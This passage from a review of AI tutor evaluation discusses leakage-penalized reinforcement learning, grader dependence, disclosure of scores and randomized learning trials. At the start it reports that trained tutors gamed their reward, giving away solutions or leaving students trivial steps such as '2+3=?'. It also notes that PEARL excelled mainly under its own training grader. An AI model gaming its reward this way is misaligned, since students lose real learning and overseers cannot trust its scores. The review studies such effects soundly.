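The tutor trained with no penalty tripled its solve gain and gave away the solution in nine out of ten sessions. Tutors trained with a small penalty also found shortcuts, such as leaving the student only "2+3=?" to work out, as the tutor in the fraction session did.

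Stricter rewards reduced both leakage and the number of problems students solved, although not smoothly. Both the solve gain (29.1) and leakage (15.1%) were higher with *λ* = 1.25 than with 0.75, so results probably vary between training runs. An even stricter version, which gave every rejected session the same negative reward regardless of what the student solved, cut leakage to 5.3% and the solve gain to 12.6.

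Choosing among these tutors requires deciding how heavily to penalize leakage. If the score is the solve gain minus a multiple of the leakage rate, LearnLM scores higher than the tutor trained with *λ* = 0.75 once that multiple exceeds about 2.2. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suspect that LearnLM gives too little direct help to students who need it. The solve gain also shares a weakness with Success@*k*, since both count answers that the student merely repeats.

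*PEARL* is a later attempt to balance more goals. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight dimensions, with scores put on a common scale so that no dimension dominated only because its scores varied more. The average score from their own reward model rose, but sessions grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. After the researchers added a length penalty, sessions shrank to 6.9 rounds and the average still rose slightly, though the scores for guidance and adapting to the student fell.

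The ranking of the finished tutor depended on who graded it:

| Grader | Before training | PEARL | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model used in training | 79.6 | 92.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 84.2 | 85.7 |

In blind comparisons, teachers preferred PEARL to the original model by 64% to 31%, but preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL by 52% to 38%. PEARL outperformed the original model on all three measures, but outperformed GPT-5.1 only with the grader it had trained on. Gemini isn't a fully independent check either, since a model from the same family labeled the reward model's training data.

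These results show that training on such rewards can improve tutoring without making the score meaningless, provided that an independent test remains. To keep an independent test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured leakage with a judge from another model family and left MathTutorBench out of training. On that benchmark, training with *λ* = 1.25 raised the tutor's scaffolding win rate from 37% to 57%. Its score for finding the student's mistake fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, so the training improved its replies but not its diagnosis.

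In another independent test, *EduFair-Bench* evaluated TutorRL-7B, a tutor from the same project. TutorRL-7B had a larger first-language gap than the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in all three subjects, including 0.14 versus 0.07 in math. Its gap in the tone of corrections was smaller, at 0.16 versus 0.29 in physics. The reward measured neither gap, so its designers could not have seen these changes in the training score.

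A test is independent only if its problems, judge and simulated student played no part in training the tutor. It stops being independent if developers repeatedly use it to choose the best version of their tutor.

### What a published score should disclose

Adak and colleagues argue that the judge, the reward model and the simulated student are part of a training method, not neutral instruments. The same is true of a published score. Someone who reads one needs to know:

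- the tutor model's exact version, its full prompt, and settings such as how long it may reason before replying
- where the test conversations came from, and how many problems, sessions, turns and students they include
- which model played the student, what its prompt contained, and how its behavior compared with that of real students
- the judge's version and prompt, and its error rates on each criterion
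- whether the score averages turns, sessions or criteria, with all weights, conditions and penalties
- how the evaluator counted empty replies and criteria that didn't apply
- the result for each criterion, and the share of replies or sessions that met all of them
- a 95% interval that allows for turns from the same session, and item-by-item results for comparing tutors
- results for different groups of students, with the direction of any gap
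- any changes to the benchmark, such as those in *Sherpa*, which removed stopping rules that could cut replies short and took a model's last yes/no verdict instead of its first
- whether the tutor's developers trained on the same problems, judge, simulated student or rubric, or used the score to choose between versions

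## Testing whether higher scores mean more learning

A tutor can get high marks from every grader even if its students still can't add fractions. To test whether the students have learned, an evaluator has to give them problems such as 1/4 + 1/5 without the tutor's help, then compare their results with those of similar students who had another tutor or none. Few studies of tutor models do this.

### The evidence ladder

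Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies into five levels by the strongest claim about learners that each study supports. The examples below illustrate these levels with a tutor that teaches fractions.

| Level | Evidence | Example | Studies that stop here | Studies here or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A component or single response works | The model names the error behind 2/5 | 12 | 88 |
| 2 | Teaching quality | Graders pass the tutor's reply on a rubric | 49 | 76 |
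| 3 | Later behavior on the task | The student reaches 5/6 after a hint | 17 | 27 |
| 4 | Learning gains | Real students do better on an unaided test | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | Transfer or delayed retention | They still do better a month later, or on a new kind of problem | 1 | 1 |

MRBench and MathTutorBench are at the second level. The third level can use a simulated student instead of a real one, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did when they trained and tested their tutors.

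Only 10 of the 88 studies measured human learning. Many of the other 78 built a simulated student, checked a judge or estimated what a student knows, and never claimed to show that anyone learned. It is fairer to count only the 34 studies that reported some result for the learner or the task. Of those, 10 measured human learning and one measured transfer or delayed retention.

The levels also don't rank research quality. A careful study of teaching quality can be better than a sloppy trial. A study reaches the fourth level by measuring learning, even if the students learned nothing extra. One of the ten tested Ruffle&Riley, a conversational tutor that engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term learning advantage.

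The ten also leave out two of the best-known trials, one by Bastani and colleagues and one by Google and Eedi, as well as any papers published after the survey stopped collecting them at the end of August 2026. The only study at the fifth level is a 2026 experiment on math practice by Oreopoulos and colleagues. Adak and colleagues cite it as evidence that immediate success and lasting learning don't always go together.

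### What students do after a reply

An evaluator who can't run a test can at least look at the student's next attempt. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha and colleagues did this for 10,235 code submissions from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. When a submission failed a test, a tutor model gave the student written feedback, and the student could try again.

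The course used one tutor in fall 2024 and another in fall 2025. Both ran on GPT-4, but the later one first picked the student's likely misconceptions from a list written by the instructors. A judge graded the feedback on the MRBench criteria. It also marked whether each sentence of feedback had influenced the student's next edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. If a student acts on three of four sentences and applies two of those three correctly, 75% of the feedback was used and 67% of the used feedback was applied correctly.

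| Measure, in percent | Earlier tutor | Later tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the mistake | 94.20 | 98.20 |
| Locates it | 89.96 | 95.81 |
| Does not reveal the answer | 93.95 | 99.65 |
| Gives guidance | 88.96 | 89.85 |
| Clear next step | 89.15 | 87.99 |
| Feedback used, lowest and highest of five assignments | 64–74 | 81–86 |
| Used feedback applied correctly, lowest and highest | 26–60 | 52–56 |

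(The earlier tutor's 89.15% is its score for a clear next step, not for withholding the answer.)

The two tutors score within six points of each other on every rubric criterion, but the difference is clearer in students' submissions. Students used more of the later tutor's feedback on all five assignments, by 9 to 21 points. They also applied it correctly much more often on the first two assignments, but not on the others, and on the fourth they applied it correctly slightly less often than the earlier students.

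A correct edit may not mean that the student learned, though. When the earlier tutor revealed the answer, students applied its feedback correctly 68% of the time, compared with 51% when it didn't. For the later tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%, although it revealed the answer in only about 25 messages. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students who were shown the answer copied it. An evaluator who looked only at the next submission would reward the tutor for giving answers away.

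The paper also concludes that students' use of feedback predicts their helpfulness ratings better than the rubric does. The evidence for this is weak. A statistical model based on the rubric and one based on use fit the ratings about equally badly, with scores of 0.0048 and 0.0047 on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Students also rated only about 38% of the submissions.

Different students took the course in the two semesters, so the tutor may not explain all of the difference in use. Students could also see which tests their code had failed, and this may have prompted some of the edits that the judge credited to the tutor. Nobody tested what the students could do afterwards without the tutor.

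### Better practice, no better exam

Students who do better with help can even learn less. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had Turkish high school students practice math with plain GPT-4, with a version of GPT-4 set up to tutor, or with no AI. All then took an exam without help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that during practice, students with plain GPT-4 did 48% better than the group without AI, but on the exam they did 17% worse.

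*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) compares this trial of 839 students with one at the Technical University of Munich. There, 452 programming students spent 90 minutes on a Java exercise with an AI tutor called Iris, with ordinary ChatGPT, or without AI. The last column gives the difference from the group without AI, in standard deviations (SD). A gain of 0.1 SD would move a median student up about four places in a class of 100.

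| Trial | Kind of help | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, math | Plain GPT-4 | Better | −0.19 SD |
| Turkey, math | GPT-4 set up to tutor | Better | −0.01 SD |
| Munich, programming | ChatGPT | Better | −0.01 SD |
| Munich, programming | Iris | Better | −0.07 SD |

A rubric that penalizes answer leakage would probably rank the tutoring version of GPT-4 above plain GPT-4, and Iris above ChatGPT. Exam results in Turkey put the two GPT-4 versions in the same order. But the tutoring version only avoided the harm seen with plain GPT-4, and *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns against reading that result as a gain in learning. In Munich, the test showed no advantage for Iris. With about 150 students in each group, the small difference in ChatGPT's favor could easily be due to chance.

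Another experiment casts doubt on the value of tailoring explanations to the student's error, which rubrics also tend to reward. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, adding a personalized explanation to a generic one did not detectably improve learning, and neither kind reliably beat showing only the correct answer. A student who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 might learn as much from seeing the correct answer, 5/6, as from being told that they added the denominators and why that doesn't work.

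More encouragingly, students in the same experiment learned more of the skills they had practiced when a tutor stepped in after every error and questioned them until they reached the right answer. They were also more interested and less frustrated. However, they spent nearly twice as long practicing, and extra time on almost any sensible exercise might have helped. A comparison group that practiced for the same amount of time would show how much of the gain came from the questions.

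### Trials that found gains

Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes in undergraduate physics. Each student received both kinds of teaching (a crossover design), so differences between students matter less. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* reports higher immediate learning gains with the tutor. The trial compared a carefully designed tutor with a class, so it can't show which of the tutor's replies helped, or whether much of the benefit came from students working at their own pace.

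Other trials have tested whole products. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with students' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which students in England take at about age 16. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the other group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 SD.

Of the 929 students who took the first test, 285 never took the last one. The Medly group lost 27.7% of its students and the comparison group lost 33.2%. This imbalance alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the extra 5.5% of students missing from the comparison group would have needed to average about 45 marks to close the gap. But the true effect would be smaller than the measured one if the students who dropped out of the Medly group were weaker and those who skipped the final test in the comparison group were stronger.

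Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a longer trial in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. They randomly assigned students to two groups. One group got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other, a program chose the difficulty of each student's next problem based on its estimates of the student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling. It updated these estimates using the number of serious attempts the student made and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot.

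The students then took a written exam in person, without AI. Those with adaptive practice scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move the median student to about the 56th percentile. The result covers 770 of the 1,047 participants. The researchers excluded the rest mainly under rules they had set in advance, for example because a student dropped out. Dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

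Both groups had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers until a student had made a real effort. Scoring the chatbot's replies with a rubric would have shown little difference between the two versions of the tutor, yet students using one of them did better on the exam. A tutor's effectiveness depends partly on how it chooses what the student does next between conversations.

### When a human checks every message

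*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a student got the first question of a math unit wrong, the platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on the student's group. The researchers randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

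The 17 supervising tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. The researchers measured three results:

| Result | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
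| Right on at least one question after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring a learning gain, because the student answers a new question without having just had help on it. LearnLM led the human tutors there by 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4, and the researchers put the probability that it was really better at 93.6%. That is promising, but the human tutors may have been just as good. The result is also weak evidence of lasting knowledge, since it rests on one multiple-choice question soon after the session. Eedi calls the result short-term transfer.

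The trial also didn't test LearnLM alone, since human tutors reviewed its drafts and sent 74.4% of them unchanged. If each draft had the same independent chance of being changed, a session with ten LearnLM messages would have had about a 5% chance of containing no edits (0.744¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so most students with sessions of that length would have had some help from a person.

Supervisors edited LearnLM's messages for reasons that a rubric might miss. In 44% of cases, the supervisor adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the student, and in about 20%, the tone. One tutor described LearnLM asking a further question about a right answer when the child only wanted to leave. A judge might give that question full marks for rigor. To measure what the supervision added, a new trial would need a third group of sessions in which nobody edits LearnLM's messages, perhaps with a tutor watching only for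 safety.

### Two Cambridge results

On December 1, 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reported that AI can teach math quickly and mostly without errors, but is less effective than one-on-one human tutoring. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give high-quality feedback.

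This may not contradict the Eedi result, because "less effective" could mean either that the tutoring was rated lower or that students learned less. If experts rated the sessions, the finding is at the second level of the ladder, and an AI tutor could give worse feedback than a person while its students did just as well on the next topic. The emphasis on feedback would fit a study based on expert ratings, though a trial could also report it.

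If the students took an unaided test and did worse after AI tutoring, the conflict with Eedi is more serious. Supervision would be the obvious difference to examine, because a person could rewrite anything LearnLM drafted. The students' ages, the length of tutoring and the AI tool could matter too. The announcement's headline finding fits either reading, so it isn't yet good evidence that students learn less from AI tutors.

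Another recent Cambridge study, apparently separate, did randomize students. According to *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by 东方财富网, researchers assigned students aged 16 to 18 at one English college to get help from Khanmigo, from a human tutor, or from a web search engine with its AI features off. The students worked on hard math problems in two 20-minute rounds. Both kinds of tutor gave hints but not answers.

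The group with human tutors solved the most problems. After the second round, the Khanmigo group reported more effort than the human-tutor group. Afterwards, 19.2% of the Khanmigo group felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the human-tutor group and 32% of the search-engine group. The analysis included answers from 149 students.

These students had help while they solved the problems, so the trial is at the third level. It shows how well each kind of support works while students have it, but not which group could solve more problems alone a week later. The Turkish trial gives reason not to assume that students who do better with help will also do better without it.

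### When students don't use the tutor

Rubrics are used to grade what a tutor writes, but many students write little for the tutor to reply to. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. During their daily remedial math sessions, randomly assigned students used Khan Academy's practice exercises with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers.

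The students gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, or an estimated 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. These gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* (Barshay, 2026) also reports no improvement over practice alone.

Almost every student (96%) tried Khanmigo. But the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

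Low use can reverse a ranking based on the quality of replies. As a simple model, suppose that

average benefit = share of mistakes where the student uses the tutor × benefit when they do

If a tutor raises the chance of fixing a misunderstanding by 30 percentage points, but students consult it for 17% of their mistakes, the average benefit across all mistakes is about 5 points. A tutor that adds 20 points but steps in for half of the mistakes has an average benefit of 10 points. Graders reading the conversations would prefer the first tutor because they never see the mistakes that led to no conversation.

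This may partly explain why the questioning tutor in *Turning Errors into Successes* did better. It didn't wait for students to ask for help, and Wood found with his computer tutors that the children who know least are often the least likely to seek it. But the two trials differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of stepping in unasked.

Other AI tutors besides Khanmigo also get little use. *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* reports that most children don't stay with AI tutors long enough to benefit. Results can also depend on the teacher. Eedi describes two trials of its homework system, one with a clear effect and one with a smaller effect that wasn't significant. In the trial with the clear effect, teachers used the homework results to plan their lessons, such as by starting the next day with the question most students had got wrong.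 In the other trial, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in class.

More access can even be harmful. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes one study in which a little practice with an AI tutor may have helped struggling middle schoolers, and another in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades.

### How to validate a rubric

The direct test of a rubric is to score several tutors with it, assign students to those tutors at random, and see whether the higher-scoring tutors produce larger learning gains. Every tutor has to teach under the same conditions, including how much time students get and whether a person edits the replies.

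Comparing two tutors isn't enough, because a rubric that scores at random would still rank the better one higher half the time. The chance of ranking five tutors correctly by luck is 1 in 120. It helps to include tutors that should do badly, such as one that gives the answer at once and one that writes pleasant messages that teach nothing.

Showing that students learn more in sessions with higher scores is also not enough, because a keen student who explains their thinking makes it easier for the tutor to respond well and would probably have learned more anyway. Randomly assigning students to tutors removes this problem, but only if the evaluator compares the tutors' average scores and average learning, not individual sessions.

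*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. It randomly assigned students to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos. Before and after that hour, the students took tests modeled on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. The tests used new questions, and the tutors never saw the final test.

After adjusting for the first test, students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or about 1.5 to 2 extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval from −2.18 to 1.03. Northcutt and colleagues call the two kinds of tutoring equivalent because this interval lies within ±4.09 points. That limit is generous, at two thirds of AI tutoring's gain over videos, but the interval is much narrower. They could not establish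 equivalence for the verbal questions alone.

The researchers also graded the AI tutors' teaching in three ways. Human tutors compared pairs of lesson plans using five questions, and compared the practice problems in those plans using three questions. For the conversations, a program checked for six elements of good tutoring, such as asking the student to explain. A conversation gets credit for an element if it appears even once, which favors long sessions and wordy tutors. A tutor that asks for one explanation in an hour gets the same credit as one that asks whenever it would help.

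Anthropic's models did well on all three rankings. But among the quarter of students who started strongest in math, four of the five highest average gains came from Google's Gemini models. This hints that the rankings and the gains may not match, but it is weak evidence because it covers only a quarter of the students and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

The students' behavior gives some support to the practice-problem ranking. On the math questions, students tended to dispute fewer answers from tutors that the experts ranked higher, with a rank correlation of 0.71. This supports the experts' judgment of accuracy, but a student can accept a correct answer without learning anything from it.

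The data are public, so anyone can compare the scores with the gains tutor by tutor. Even a perfect rubric might look mediocre in this comparison. The study has about 150 AI sessions per tutor, and the published limits imply that individual gains have a standard deviation of about 16.4 points. The standard error of one tutor's average gain is then roughly 16.4 / √150, or 1.3 points. If the tutors' true averages differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest correlation a perfect rubric could be expected to show is

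√(1² / (1² + 1.3²)) ≈ 0.6

A low correlation would therefore not prove that the rubric is worthless. Evaluators can plan for this by calculating how many students they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations between two tutors, the number of students per tutor is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For *d* = 0.15, the effect in the Taipei trial, this is about 700 students per tutor. A first test that explains half of the variation in final scores would cut the number to about 350. Testing five tutors would still take 1,750 students, too many for most research groups.

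A smaller trial can test one criterion at a time. The evaluator runs the same model with two prompts that differ in a single behavior, such as whether the tutor asks for the student's reasoning before giving a hint. Judges confirm that the behavior changed and that scores on the other criteria didn't. Students take one unaided test straight after the sessions and another a few weeks later. For fractions, the later test should include sums such as 3/4 + 2/5 and a problem where the student has to decide whether to add. If the two groups do equally well and the trial was large enough to detect a useful difference, the evaluator has little reason to keep giving points for that behavior.
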